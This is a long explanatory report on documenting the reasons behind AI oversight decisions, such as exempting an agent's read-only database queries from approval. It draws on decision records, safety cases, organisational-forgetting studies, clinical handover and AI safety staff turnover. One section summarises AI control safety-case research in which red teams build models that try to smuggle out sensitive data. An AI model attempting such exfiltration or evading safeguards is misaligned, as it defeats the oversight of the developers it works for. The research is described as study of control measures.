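In 1988 Jonathan Grudin, who studied why software for groups fails, pointed out that some people do the extra work while others get the benefit. Better notation alone cannot fix this problem. The reviewers who map the database exemption will have left by the time anyone needs the map. One expert whom Hall and colleagues interviewed described the beneficiary as an unknown person in an unknown future with an unknown purpose, and said that documentation is the first thing to go when people get busy.

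### Answers to the objections about cost

Shipman and Marshall proposed incremental formalization, in which people first write in whatever form suits them and add structure later, with some help from software. The company could keep the ordinary notes of its meeting and turn them into a map only if the exemption became important or controversial, which would greatly reduce the initial work. But everyone who attended may have left by then, and whoever draws the map would have to guess which remarks were serious objections.

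Another option is to have a facilitator do the recording. The participants can then concentrate on the exemption, and object if the map on the screen misrepresents them. This worked for Conklin and Selvin, but it requires rare skills. Selvin's company eventually had to hire an outside firm and train its consultants to meet the demand for sessions. One of Hall's interviewees also stressed that facilitators make ethical choices about what to record and leave out. An organisation should therefore be cautious about giving the job to the manager who requested the exemption.

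Experience with DRed suggests that a facilitator is not always necessary. Two of the four experts had seen trained engineers record their own reasoning, alone or in groups, and one was surprised that this was useful at the time as well as later. Another expert mentioned that a group could, with less effort, record its meeting and let software transcribe it, but warned that this may only shift the work to whoever has to find anything useful in the transcript.

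The best answer to Grudin is that the people who make the map can benefit from it immediately. In 1993, Wallace's team observed that designers often forgot earlier arguments and repeated steps, which a visible map should help them avoid. Buckingham Shum and colleagues argue that a well-run session slows people down enough to stop information from getting lost, keeps up momentum and makes conflict less personal. In one early project, Selvin used a map with staff from several parts of a human resources department who were designing a shared telephone helpline. The staff said they listened to one another more attentively than before. Most of this evidence comes from people who developed or promoted the tools, but it fits the pattern of adoption. Engineers used maps to investigate accidents, while the designers in Sutcliffe and Ryan's study saw little use for maps in their current work and did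 not use them.

### Safety cases for AI

The nearest current equivalent in AI is the safety case, which Google DeepMind's framework relies on. A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so that a reader can look for the weakest one. An IBIS map includes the arguments for every position, whereas a safety case supports one conclusion. It may include objections, but it need not record which other safeguards were considered or who preferred them.

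Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025), in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, show what such an argument could look like for an AI agent. They argue that a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company will not smuggle out sensitive information. The evidence comes from a test in which a red team, playing the attacker, builds models that try to do so. The argument depends on three claims: the red team has drawn out the models' full ability to steal data, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developers are cautious when they predict real risks from the test results.

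Everyday oversight decisions can undermine the second claim. Suppose the invented company had tested its agent with a person approving every query, and then exempted read-only queries from approval. The safety case would still describe the old arrangement. Each later exemption would make it less accurate, and the people granting the exemptions might not know that a safety case existed.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, published by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues at the end of 2024, addresses this with a method borrowed from the self-driving car industry. Developers link claims in the safety case to measurements of the running system, and software alerts them when a measurement no longer supports a claim. The database company could have linked "the copy holds no personal data" to a weekly scan for names and addresses. The researchers demonstrated the method on a template for a safety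 case about hacking abilities, so it remains largely untested for oversight of agents in daily use. It also works only for assumptions that someone has written down and can measure, and it is harder to measure whether reviewers still pay attention than to scan for personal data.

Developers currently rely more on periodic revision. Anthropic leaves three to six months between Risk Reports, a short interval by the standards of most industries, but exemptions can change much faster. Between revisions, successors can check the failure conditions that companies must state under the EU's code of practice, if the people who change safeguards can see them.

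### When a full record is worth the cost

No study has measured the benefits of mapping debates about AI oversight or the time and money it takes, so choosing which decisions to map is a matter of judgment. The evidence from engineering supports a full record when people seriously disagree, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the participants need to work through the argument anyway. Decisions to let agents change production systems without approval, or to switch off a monitor for a large group of staff, would often qualify. An investigation into an agent's harmful action is perhaps the best candidate, because it most resembles the work for which Rolls-Royce's engineers chose DRed. For these decisions, an organisation could reasonably pay for a trained facilitator and an hour or two of tidying up afterwards.

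Most exemptions do not justify a full map. Dayos's decision to let its agent reset passwords, for example, covers a narrow task and comes with regular audits. The database exemption probably didn't justify one either when the company granted it, since the queries were read-only and the copy held nothing personal. A few sentences stating that assumption and the unanswered question about new data would have given the successor most of what mattered. The company would have had better reason to map the debate over a general rule letting every team exempt its agents' read-only queries, because one mistaken assumption could have affected dozens of databases.

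## Writing short records of the decisions that matter most

People who favour short records would write about a page on each important decision and little or nothing on the rest. Michael Nygard, a software developer, made the case in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). He argued that nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date, whereas small ones at least have a chance of being read and updated. He also wrote that a newcomer who finds a decision without its reasons can accept it blindly, which is harmful if circumstances have changed, or reverse it blindly, which is harmful if it served a purpose that nobody has noticed. In his view, a team that accepts too many unexplained decisions becomes afraid to change anything.

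### The architecture decision record

Nygard's remedy was the architecture decision record (ADR), a short text file about one software design choice. Teams write ADRs only for significant choices, such as those that affect a system's structure, its dependencies or the way its parts connect. Each record is one or two pages long and has five parts:

- **Title:** a number and a short noun phrase.
- **Context:** the technical, political and social pressures on the decision, in neutral language. If they conflict, the writer should point this out.
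- **Decision:** what the team will do, in full sentences that begin "We will".
- **Status:** "proposed" until people agree, then "accepted", and later "deprecated" or "superseded" if another record changes or reverses the decision.
- **Consequences:** all the expected results, including the unwelcome ones.

Nygard asked writers to write each record as if talking to a future developer, in proper paragraphs. The consequences of one decision often become the context of the next, so a reader can follow a series of choices from record to record.

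Teams number their ADRs in order and never reuse a number. When they reverse a decision, they write a new record and keep the old one, changing only its status to "superseded" with a reference to the replacement. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, says that nobody should reopen or edit a record once a team has accepted it. Readers can then work out which decision was in force at any time. This would help a successor who has to defend an old exemption to an auditor, because nobody will have improved the original reasons with hindsight. But false statements stay in the record too. Three years on, someone reading the database exemption's record would still read that the copy holds no personal data, and the status would still be "accepted" unless somebody had written a replacement.

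### The database exemption as an ADR

The invented company could have recorded its exemption like this:

> **ADR 12: Exemption of read-only queries from approval**
>
> **Context:** A person approves each query that the maintenance agent sends to the copy of the main database. Reviewers approve almost all of them. We do not know whether this is because the queries are harmless or because reviewers have stopped reading them. The queries cannot alter data. The copy holds no personal data today, but the database team can add tables without asking us. Reviewers have too little time for riskier requests.
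>
> **Decision:** We will let the agent run read-only queries to the copy without approval. Queries to other databases will still need approval.
>
> **Status:** Accepted.
>
> **Consequences:** Reviewers will have more time for riskier requests. Nobody will be able to stop an unusually large extraction. If personal data enters the copy, the agent will be able to read it unchecked, and we will have to reconsider this decision. We have not decided who will tell us if that happens.

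A successor could see from this which assumption had failed and what else had worried the people who granted the exemption. If the successor then required approval again for the tables with personal data, the new rule might become ADR 31, and the status of ADR 12 would change to "superseded by ADR 31".

The quality of the record depends more on the writer than on the format. Someone in a hurry could have filled in all five parts by writing that the queries were harmless and that work would go faster. The example omits the two options the company rejected, because Nygard's template has no field for them. A successor might propose exempting only listed tables without knowing the company had already rejected it. The template also has no field for who may challenge the decision, or how.

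### MADR and Y-statements

Markdown Architectural Decision Records (MADR), first released in 2017, is a more detailed template named after a simple way of formatting plain text. Olaf Zimmermann, a software architect, explains it in ZIO's *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (2022). The writer lists the options the team considered and justifies the choice. Optional parts cover the good and bad points of each option, who decided, whom they consulted, and how someone will check that people carried out the decision. The writer can also record assumptions, the team's confidence and when to revisit the decision. Zimmermann warns against padding the list of options with pseudo-alternatives. MADR's *Markdown Any Decision Records* offers the template for any important decision, so an oversight team could use it without much adaptation.

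Zimmermann had earlier devised the Y-statement, which records a decision in one sentence with fixed slots. For the exemption, it might read: "In the context of reviewing the maintenance agent's queries, facing a shortage of reviewers' time, we decided to exempt read-only queries to the database copy, and against exempting listed tables only or reviewing a sample, to achieve closer review of riskier requests, accepting that nobody will be able to stop an unusually large extraction." This includes the rejected options but omits the condition about personal data, because the format has no slot for assumptions.

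| | Nygard's ADR | Full MADR | Y-statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One or two pages | About a page | One sentence |
| Rejected options | No field | Listed, with optional pros and cons | Named |
| Assumptions | No separate field, but fit under context | Optional | No slot |
| Who decided | No field | Optional | No slot |
| Status | Included | Optional | No slot |
| When to revisit | No field | Optional | No slot |

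Teams can add what they need to Nygard's format. The article on Fowler's website recommends keeping the record to about a page and including every serious alternative, how confident the team is, and what changes should make the team reconsider. The team's confidence and the reasons to reconsider seem worth including for an exemption.

### How teams use short records

Much of the evidence on ADRs comes from public software projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues, 2023) found that few projects used ADRs, though the number doing so was rising every year. The researchers searched for text files with "decision" in the name and checked the results by hand, which left 921 repositories (project folders) with at least one ADR. Most used Nygard's template. MADR had a 16% share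 among repositories with more than ten records, according to JavaLand's slides *ADR, MADR, eADR* (2026), which draw on the same study.

About half of the repositories held only one to five ADRs. Buchgeher and colleagues infer that these teams had tried the method without really adopting it. That is probably true of many, but a small project that records only its most important decisions might also need no more than five. In projects that used ADRs more systematically, two or more people wrote them over a longer period.

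Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, studied 5,800 ADRs from the same set of repositories. Developers had marked about 63% of them "accepted" or the equivalent from the start, which the researchers regard as bypassing the deliberation that ADRs should capture. But the developers may have deliberated before they wrote the records. Keeling and Runde report that, during two years of using ADRs in a team at IBM, colleagues who wrote up ideas too early caused many rounds of revision, so the team made a rule to argue at a whiteboard first and write the record once it had decided. Either way, people wrote many of these records after the decision was made, when post hoc rationalization is easier.

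Santana Junior and colleagues also found mostly small correlations between characteristics of ADRs, such as length, and measures of project quality, such as how quickly developers resolved problems. These results give little reason to think that ADRs make software better, but they leave open whether ADRs help a newcomer understand it.

Some of the files have since moved or disappeared. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) returned to the 921 repositories that Buchgeher's team had collected by January 2022 and could still obtain 882. They selected 1,235 ADRs in recognisable templates from the larger and more active projects and found 980 (79%) at their original location. A renamed file still exists, but old links to it no longer work. The rule against deleting records therefore isn't enough if people can move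 them without updating the links.

*Architecture Decision Records in Practice* (Ahmeti, Linder and colleagues, 2024) describes how two teams at a Swedish engineering and consulting company adopted ADRs over three months. The teams maintained a system that all 19,000 employees used. Five of the six people surveyed beforehand said colleagues documented design decisions only rarely or occasionally. Staff relied on one another's memories, and each new arrival took up experienced developers' time. At an introductory workshop, staff asked for an extra section on rejected options. The teams also agreed that a second developer would review each ADR and everyone would discuss new ones at a fortnightly meeting.

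The researchers concluded that architecture decision records (ADRs) dealt well with the lack of a documentation habit, the transfer of knowledge, and uncertainty about what to write down. ADRs did not solve the problem of decisions that affected several teams' parts of the system, and an AI oversight team would probably have the same difficulty with a rule that covers several departments' agents. How useful staff found ADRs also depended heavily on where the teams stored them. Three months is too short to show what happens when the original staff leave. In a shorter report, *Exploring the Adoption and Effectiveness of Architecture Decision Records*, Ahmeti, Linder and Wohlrab (2023) noted that practitioners still worried about documenting too much or too little.

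The IBM team used ADRs for longer, and its experience gives some idea of how they help when staff change. Its nine developers wrote more than 80 ADRs. One developer who joined for a few months read several after lunch and was writing code the next morning. The team also once rejected a proposed change of technology in favour of something simpler. When requirements changed, it reopened the record, accepted the proposal and started work smoothly.

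The same team also had trouble keeping the practice selective and getting everyone to take part. One early ADR merely recorded that users could adjust a certain number. Keeling, the lead architect, had to keep telling colleagues, "Not every decision we make should go into an ADR!" After two years, only about half the team wrote ADRs regularly, and Runde wondered whether the practice would have continued without the two senior colleagues who promoted it. Nine months after launch, some systems began to buckle under heavy use, a problem the team had predicted in an ADR and then forgotten. Staff could forget an accurate record of the database exemption in the same way.

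### An experiment with two templates

Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026), in *One Size Fits All?*, ran what they believe is the first direct comparison of ADR templates. Two of them scored five templates and put MADR slightly ahead of Nygard's, at 0.900 against 0.868 out of 1. The team then ran a crossover study in which 33 software engineering students each wrote up one decision with one of these two templates and, a week later, a different decision with the other. About half began with each template, so that practice would not favour either.

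The students' results reversed the ranking. Nygard's template had a median score of about 0.8, and MADR about 0.7. The p-value was 0.002, which means a difference at least this large would be very unlikely if the templates performed equally. Nygard's template did better for about four students in five.

However, the experiment measured writing and preference, not whether anyone could use the records later. No student had to answer a question or change a system using another student's record. Half of the score came from how quickly students wrote, how rarely they consulted the instructions, and how objective they found the template. A shorter template has an advantage in writing time. Another 35% of the score came from whether students would recommend the template, and the remaining 15% from whether they could identify its main fields.

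Several students thought MADR explained the reasons for a decision more fully, and one would choose it for large projects or important presentations to senior managers. Teams could reasonably use Nygard's template for ordinary exemptions and MADR for the most serious ones, but nobody has tested that combination with successors.

### Choosing what to include

A team can also save effort by leaving out items that readers are unlikely to need. In *Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation*, Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten proposed choosing items based on how people will use the record. They estimate the return for each use by multiplying its probability by its benefit, then dividing by the cost of writing and maintaining the information it requires.

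The method works only if different uses of a record require different information. To test this, the researchers gave 50 master's students new requirements and records of decisions by a colleague who had supposedly left. Each student carried out five tasks, such as checking a design or judging the effects of a change, and after each one rated 13 kinds of information as required, optional or useless. On average, 91% of students rated the question being decided as required, compared with 72% for the alternatives, 67% for the arguments, 49% for the assumptions and 25% for the decision's status.

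A second experiment brought the total to 75 students. Across the tasks, a record limited to the items students required at least half of the time had about half as many items as a full record, so it would take about half the effort to write if every item took equally long. These figures reflect what students thought they needed, and the experiments did not establish that people with the shorter record would reach equally good conclusions.

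A general cut-off of 50% would have excluded assumptions, at 49%, even though a failed assumption is what the successor at the database company needs to find. Students valued assumptions more when they checked a design or judged the effects of a change than when they looked for mistakes in the original designer's knowledge. Checking an inherited exemption is much closer to the first two tasks, so a company that chose items according to how the record would be used would probably keep the assumptions.

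### What records cost and save

Falessi and colleagues tailor the contents of a record, but an organisation must also choose which decisions to record. Suppose it makes 400 oversight decisions over several years and spends half an hour recording each, or 200 hours in total. Successors later reopen 20 of the decisions. They get their answer from the record 41% of the time, the share Laurent Karsenty found in his test of design records, and each answer saves 6 hours of investigation. In total, the records would save about 49 hours (20 × 0.41 × 6).

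If the organisation instead chooses 40 decisions to record, and these include 16 of those 20, writing the records takes 20 hours and saves about 39 hours (16 × 0.41 × 6). The table also includes two variations. In one, each record takes ten minutes, which is Keeling's estimate for writing an ADR once a team has decided. In the other, the organisation picks its 40 decisions at random.

| Plan | Hours spent | Reopened decisions covered | Hours saved | Net result |
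|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record all 400, half an hour each | 200 | 20 | 49 | Loss of 151 |
| Record all 400, ten minutes each | 67 | 20 | 49 | Loss of 18 |
| Record 40 well-chosen decisions, half an hour each | 20 | 16 | 39 | Gain of 19 |
| Record 40 at random, half an hour each | 20 | 2 | 5 | Loss of 15 |

All these numbers except the 41% and the ten minutes are invented, and an organisation should substitute its own. With these numbers, a record saves 2.46 hours (0.41 × 6) whenever someone reopens the decision. A record that takes half an hour to write saves time overall if the chance of reopening is above about 20% (0.5 ÷ 2.46). If it takes ten minutes, the threshold falls to about 7%. AI that drafts records might lower it further, if the drafts give the real reasons.

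The calculation counts only working time, not the harm a record helps to avoid. Suppose a record has a 1% chance of preventing an incident that would take 500 hours to clean up. On average, that saves 5 hours, ten times as long as the record takes to write. Some damage, such as a leak of medical data, is hard to measure in hours. Rare but serious decisions, such as switching off a monitor for thousands of staff, may therefore be worth recording even when the calculation doesn't favor it.

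### Can anyone predict which decisions will matter?

An obvious objection to selective recording is that nobody knows in advance which decisions successors will ask about. Falessi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and observe that some writers respond by documenting everything, until the records take too much work to write, maintain or read. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for keeping reasons in the history of code changes, adds that small decisions are far more numerous than architectural ones, and that teams lose the reasons for them most often. An engineer who grants an AI agent a standing permission with one click is making a small decision of this kind.

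The organisation doesn't have to choose perfectly which decisions to record, though. In the example, 40 records save more time than they take if they cover at least nine of the 20 reopened decisions. That is still far more than the two it could expect to cover by choosing at random.

ZIO lists seven signs of importance that are visible when a decision is made: high business value or risk, concern among the people affected, demanding quality requirements, dependence on something external, effects across the system, novelty, and a history of trouble with similar choices. The database exemption would have seemed low-risk when the company granted it. But it depended on database contents that another team could change, and it may have been the company's first exemption for an agent. An oversight team should probably give the most weight to dependence on things outside its control, because an exemption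 that depends on them can become dangerous without anyone making a new decision about it.

No study has tested how well these signs predict which oversight decisions people will reopen, and the signs are bound to miss some that looked trivial at first. The organisation could therefore write one sentence about each of the other 360 decisions, including any condition it depends on, which would take 12 hours at two minutes each. Even if those sentences were as informative as full records, they would save only about 10 hours on the four remaining reopened decisions, so the reason to write them would be the harm they might prevent.

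## Keeping the knowledge in people and routines

A short record contains only what its writer could put into words and thought worth mentioning. Someone who has reviewed an AI agent's requests for two years may also know which team tends to understate its risks, which alerts usually come before a real problem, and whom to ask about a strange query. People who care most about this kind of knowledge would put less effort into files and more into handovers, rotation between teams, and periods when outgoing and incoming staff work together.

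### The case for relying on people

A successor who works beside the person who granted an exemption can watch how that person treats borderline cases and ask questions that no writer would have foreseen. A colleague who hears that the database team is about to load customer records into the copy can also object immediately, without being asked. A written record helps only if somebody opens it, and many NASA managers did not consult the agency's lessons database.

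Sune and Fernandez's interviews with university lecturers offer some support for this view. Replacing a lecturer was easier on courses where everyone could teach everything than on those where each person specialised. About 9% of the lecturers had sat in on a senior colleague's lectures when they first joined a course, to pick up what nobody had written down. Courses that lost their coordinator, who knew the most, went through more changes and took much longer to settle. An organisation that followed this example would make sure at least two people could explain each important exemption.

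### How researchers measure forgetting

Most research on what organisations lose over time starts from the learning curve, the tendency for the time or cost of each unit to fall as an organisation gains experience. In the simplest version, experience only accumulates. Models of forgetting let it lose value:

*experience now = λ × experience one period ago + experience gained since*

λ (lambda) is the share of its knowledge the organisation retains from one period to the next. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing.

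Suppose a team of reviewers investigates ten alerts a month and retains 90% of its experience each month. Its stock of experience is 10 after the first month, 19 after the second (0.9 × 10 + 10) and 27.1 after the third. The stock levels off at 100, where the team loses ten units a month and gains ten. If investigations stop for six months once the stock is near 100, it falls to about 53 (100 × 0.9⁶). If every doubling of experience cuts the time per alert by 20%, an alert that took ten hours before the break would take about 12.3 hours after it.

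Researchers estimate λ by finding the value that best fits an organisation's output. They infer forgetting from performance, so they can mistake the effects of a strike or a parts shortage for forgetting unless they account for those events.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple published the best-known estimate of how fast organisations lose knowledge in 1990. They studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. César Hidalgo, quoted in kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts the loss they found at 15% to 25% of knowledge a month. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) rebuilt the data from documents in the National Archives, allowed for changes in what the yards were building, and found much smaller losses that "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3% to 6%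 a month.

*The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania weekly for a year and a half and found that they kept only 47.4% of their knowledge from one month to the next. Loss was much slower at the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed, which Lanier Benkard estimated in 2000 had retained 61% over a year. Some economists doubt that results like these reflect forgetting. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at another manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, and had seen what happens on an assembly line when production slows. With their colleague Kleiner, they asked whether workers really forget or whether other disruptions raise costs.

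In the most detailed study, *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) estimated that ambulance companies in Mississippi retained about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next. The table converts all these estimates to a common period.

| Setting | Estimated retention | Left after a year without new experience |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | 75–85% a month | 3–14% |
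| Liberty ships, Thompson's estimate | 94–97% a month, possibly 100% | 48–69%, possibly 100% |
| Pizza stores | 47% a month | Almost nothing |
| Lockheed aircraft | About 96% a month | 61% |
| Ambulance companies | 70% a quarter | 24% |

The range is too wide to predict how fast an AI oversight team would forget. Even the two shipyard estimates, which cover the same yards, differ on whether the yards forgot much at all.

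### How much of the loss comes from people leaving

Argote and her colleagues found that hiring and firing had no significant effect on the shipyards' productivity. López and Suñé report in *Turnover-induced Forgetting* that Darr and colleagues suspected high turnover caused the pizza stores to lose knowledge, but could not confirm it. Researchers who have only a company's total output cannot easily separate the effect of people leaving from that of people getting out of practice.

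David and Brachet could separate them because they knew which paramedic had attended each patient. They used about 613,000 ambulance runs for injured patients between 1991 and 2005 to reconstruct each paramedic's experience. They then measured how long crews took from alert to arrival at hospital on runs from 2001 onwards. The companies retained 77.1% of the past experience of paramedics who stayed from one quarter to the next, but 36.9% of that of those who left.

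The average paramedic had built up experience worth about 209 runs. If that person stayed, fading skill would reduce this to about 161 runs a quarter later, a loss of 48. If the person left, the company would retain the equivalent of only about 77 runs, a further loss of 84 and nearly twice the loss from fading skill. After allowing for what a new paramedic contributes, David and Brachet attributed about 62% of the forgetting to turnover.

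This is the best evidence that departures matter, but the effect was modest. A paramedic with 50% more experience completed a run about 40 seconds faster, against an average of 36 minutes. David and Brachet also argue that a company that doesn't record its experience may make both kinds of loss worse, because staff have no records to refresh their memories and newcomers have none to consult.

People are not always the safest place to keep knowledge. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer. More than 16% of the quality gains from everyday experience disappeared each year. The losses were smaller where suppliers had built the knowledge into technology than where they kept it in routines or in people. So the database company might have done better with an automatic scan for personal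 data than with a colleague who remembered why such data mattered.

Growth can have a similar effect to departures. López and Suñé followed a production line at a salted codfish plant for 225 shifts. About three permanent workers cut the fish until the busy season, when temporary staff brought the line to between six and ten people. Productivity fell because the inexperienced workers diluted the line's knowledge, even though none of that knowledge had been lost. AI companies have grown quickly, and an oversight team that expands from four people to twelve in a year has eight new members who need to learn the reasons behind earlier decisions, even if nobody resigns.

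All these studies measure performance, such as hours per ship or minutes per ambulance run, and not whether anyone remembers the reasons for a decision. A crew can follow a protocol quickly without knowing what it is for. The database agent would answer queries just as fast after everyone who remembered the condition about personal data had left, so the loss would not show up in productivity figures. People might even forget reasons faster than they lose skills. A paramedic practises every week, but someone who granted an exemption three years ago may not have needed to think about it since, so an organisation can lose its reasons even if all its staff stay.

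### How routines cushion turnover

Argote and her colleagues suggested that the shipyards' structure might have protected them from turnover. Rao and Argote (2006), in *Organizational learning and forgetting*, tested that idea in an experiment that varied whether groups had specified roles and routines, and whether newcomers replaced departing members. According to Sune and Fernandez's summary, groups with turnover performed better if they had clear roles and routines, while structure made no difference in groups whose members stayed. Structure reduced the damage from turnover but didn't remove it, since the stable groups still improved more than those with turnover.

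Kathleen Carley's 1992 computer simulations support the same conclusion. Simulated hierarchies lost less from turnover than teams did, because managers retained information and limited the harm any one newcomer could do. Teams learned faster when the new staff were novices or fitted in well. An organisation with high turnover might therefore accept slower learning in order to have a post whose holder must reconfirm every exemption.

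A routine can keep protecting a company after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. For example, the database team might have to ask the agent's reviewers before adding any table to the copy. But a later manager who saw only a two-day delay for each new table might abolish the rule. The people who set up such a routine should probably explain the reason in the form or checklist that staff use, where anyone proposing to remove the routine would see it.

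Rotating staff between teams spreads knowledge before anyone leaves, though a group may ignore what a newcomer knows. Aimée Kane, Linda Argote and John Levine tested this in 2005 with groups of students who folded paper boats. When a student brought a better method to a new group, the group was more likely to adopt it if everyone felt they belonged to the same larger group. A reviewer on loan from a rival department may therefore have less influence than the organisation expects.

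### Structured handover in hospitals

The best evidence on handover comes from hospitals, where doctors transfer responsibility for patients at every change of shift. The I-PASS method divides each handover into five steps, which are adapted to the database exemption in the right-hand column.

| Step | What the outgoing doctor or the successor does | Database exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Outgoing doctor says how sick the patient is | Low risk while the copy holds no personal data |
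| Patient summary | Outgoing doctor gives the history and the plan | Reviewers approved almost every query and were short of time |
| Action list | Outgoing doctor lists tasks, with times and people responsible | Check the copy's contents every month |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | Outgoing doctor explains what might go wrong and what to do | If personal data appears, require approval again |
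| Synthesis by receiver | Successor repeats the main points and asks questions | Successor explains the exemption back, and the outgoing reviewer corrects any mistakes |

Amy Starmer and colleagues reported the main study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. Nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada trained their junior doctors in the method, had senior doctors observe handovers and give feedback, and ran a campaign to keep the practice going. Researchers examined 10,740 admissions and looked for mistakes instead of waiting for staff to report them. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

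Harm that better communication could not have prevented barely changed, which makes it more likely that the handovers caused the improvement. But the study compared each hospital with its own past, so other changes over the same period might explain part of the result. Errors also fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. A later trial introduced the method to children's intensive care units in Argentina in random order. Handovers improved, but preventable harm did not fall.

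I-PASS also doesn't show that speech can replace writing, because doctors using it work from a written summary as well. In a small British experiment by Pothier and colleagues in 2005, nurses passed information about 12 simulated patients along a chain of five handovers. When they relied on speech alone, all the information was lost after three handovers. When they took their own notes, 31% survived all five. When a typed sheet accompanied the conversation, very little was lost. Responsibility for an exemption that lasts several years could easily pass through five people.

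A hospital handover also has advantages that an oversight handover lacks. The next doctor sees the patient within hours and can usually tell if the patient is getting worse. The person who inherits the database exemption may have no reason to think about it for two years, by which time their memory of even a good conversation will have faded. Nobody has tested structured handover for oversight decisions about AI agents. Having the successor explain the exemption back is probably the step most worth copying, because it exposes misunderstandings while someone who knows the answer is still there to correct them.

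### What newcomers can contribute

Turnover also has benefits, as the organisational theorist James March showed with a simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). The simulated world had 30 features, each either true or false. An organisation's 50 members held beliefs about these features, and the organisation had its own set of beliefs, which March called its code. Members gradually adopted the beliefs in the code, and the code changed to match members whose beliefs were more accurate.

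If members adopted the official beliefs quickly, everyone soon agreed, and the organisation stopped learning while many of its beliefs were still wrong. In that case, moderate turnover made the official beliefs more accurate. The average recruit knew less than the person who had left, but recruits disagreed with the official beliefs in different ways, and the organisation could learn from those disagreements. Turnover mattered even more when the world kept changing, because a stable group whose members all agreed did not notice that its beliefs were out of date.

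The database company fits this pattern fairly well. Its reviewers might all have come to believe that read-only access is harmless, and a new colleague could be the first to ask what the copy now contains. A thorough handover might have taught that colleague the same belief. But in March's model, the organization can identify the members who know more than its code contains. A real company often cannot tell whether a newcomer's objection is an insight or a misunderstanding unless it knows the original reason.

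Field evidence for the benefits of turnover is more limited. Glebbeek and Bax studied the offices of a temporary employment agency in 2004. According to Sune and Fernandez, the study found that high turnover reduced performance, while at low levels more turnover had a neutral or positive effect. The support for this pattern was limited, and performance at an employment agency depends heavily on knowing individual clients.

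Organisations may also want to forget some of what they know. Mariano, Casey and Olivera (2020), in *Organizational forgetting Part I*, reviewed a scattered literature and distinguished accidental from purposeful forgetting. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, an article for managers, advises companies to work out which knowledge to retain and which to forget. Withdrawing an outdated exemption would be useful purposeful forgetting, whereas organisations usually lose the reason for an exemption by accident.

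A company could get some of both benefits by changing the order of a handover. The successor would first examine the exemption alone and write down any doubts before hearing the original reasons. This would take perhaps an extra half hour, and the outgoing reviewer might learn something too.

### How quickly safety staff change at AI developers

Leading AI developers don't publish turnover rates for their safety teams, but OpenAI's senior safety staff have changed often. The company set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to study how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Aleksander Madry, the first head of preparedness, moved to other work within the company that July, after about nine months in the role. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on readiness for advanced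 AI, left in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team. Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety, left the following month.

More changes came in the summer of 2026. On 9 July, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that a top safety and policy executive would leave on 24 July, and that several former colleagues had already moved to Anthropic. Two days later, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) named Johannes Heidecke as the departing head of safety. OpenAI was merging its safety and research work under a new vice president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that Heidecke's replacement would lead both research and safety teams.

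Reports emerged in August that OpenAI had also broken up its preparedness team, which assesses whether its models could cause catastrophes. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described this as part of a restructuring. The *Financial Times* dated it to July, but OpenAI disputed the story and said that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if OpenAI is right, anyone asking about a decision from early 2026 would have found a different person in charge of safety by the autumn.

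Anthropic has also had turnover in key posts. Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, about a year after the company adopted its scaling policy. Both men were co-founders, and McCandlish stayed at the company, so Kaplan could still ask him about earlier decisions. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, left Anthropic in February 2026.

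News reports are a poor guide to overall turnover because they rarely cover safety researchers who stay. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These figures cover all staff and predate the changes of 2026. They suggest that most people who make an oversight decision will still be at the company a year later, although they may have changed jobs within it.

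### When a whole team leaves at once

Suppose five people at a company with OpenAI's estimated retention approve an exemption. If people keep leaving at the same rate, each of the five has about a 45% chance of having left after three years. If their departures are independent, the chance that all five have left is about 2% (0.45⁵), so ordinary turnover would usually leave at least one person who could explain the exemption.

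But departures are often not independent. A company can dissolve a team in a day, or a respected leader's colleagues may follow them to a competitor, and the company may at the same time replace an AI model that reviews requests. The 2% figure then means very little. The ambulance study cannot show what happens then, because its companies generally lost paramedics one at a time and still had colleagues to train the replacements.

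A team also knows things as a group that its members do not know separately, such as who remembers what. In an experiment published in 1995, Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote taught students to assemble a radio. Groups that had trained together later made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained individually, partly because they knew who was good at which part. If a company moves the five members of a team to different departments, it may lose this advantage even though all five still work there.

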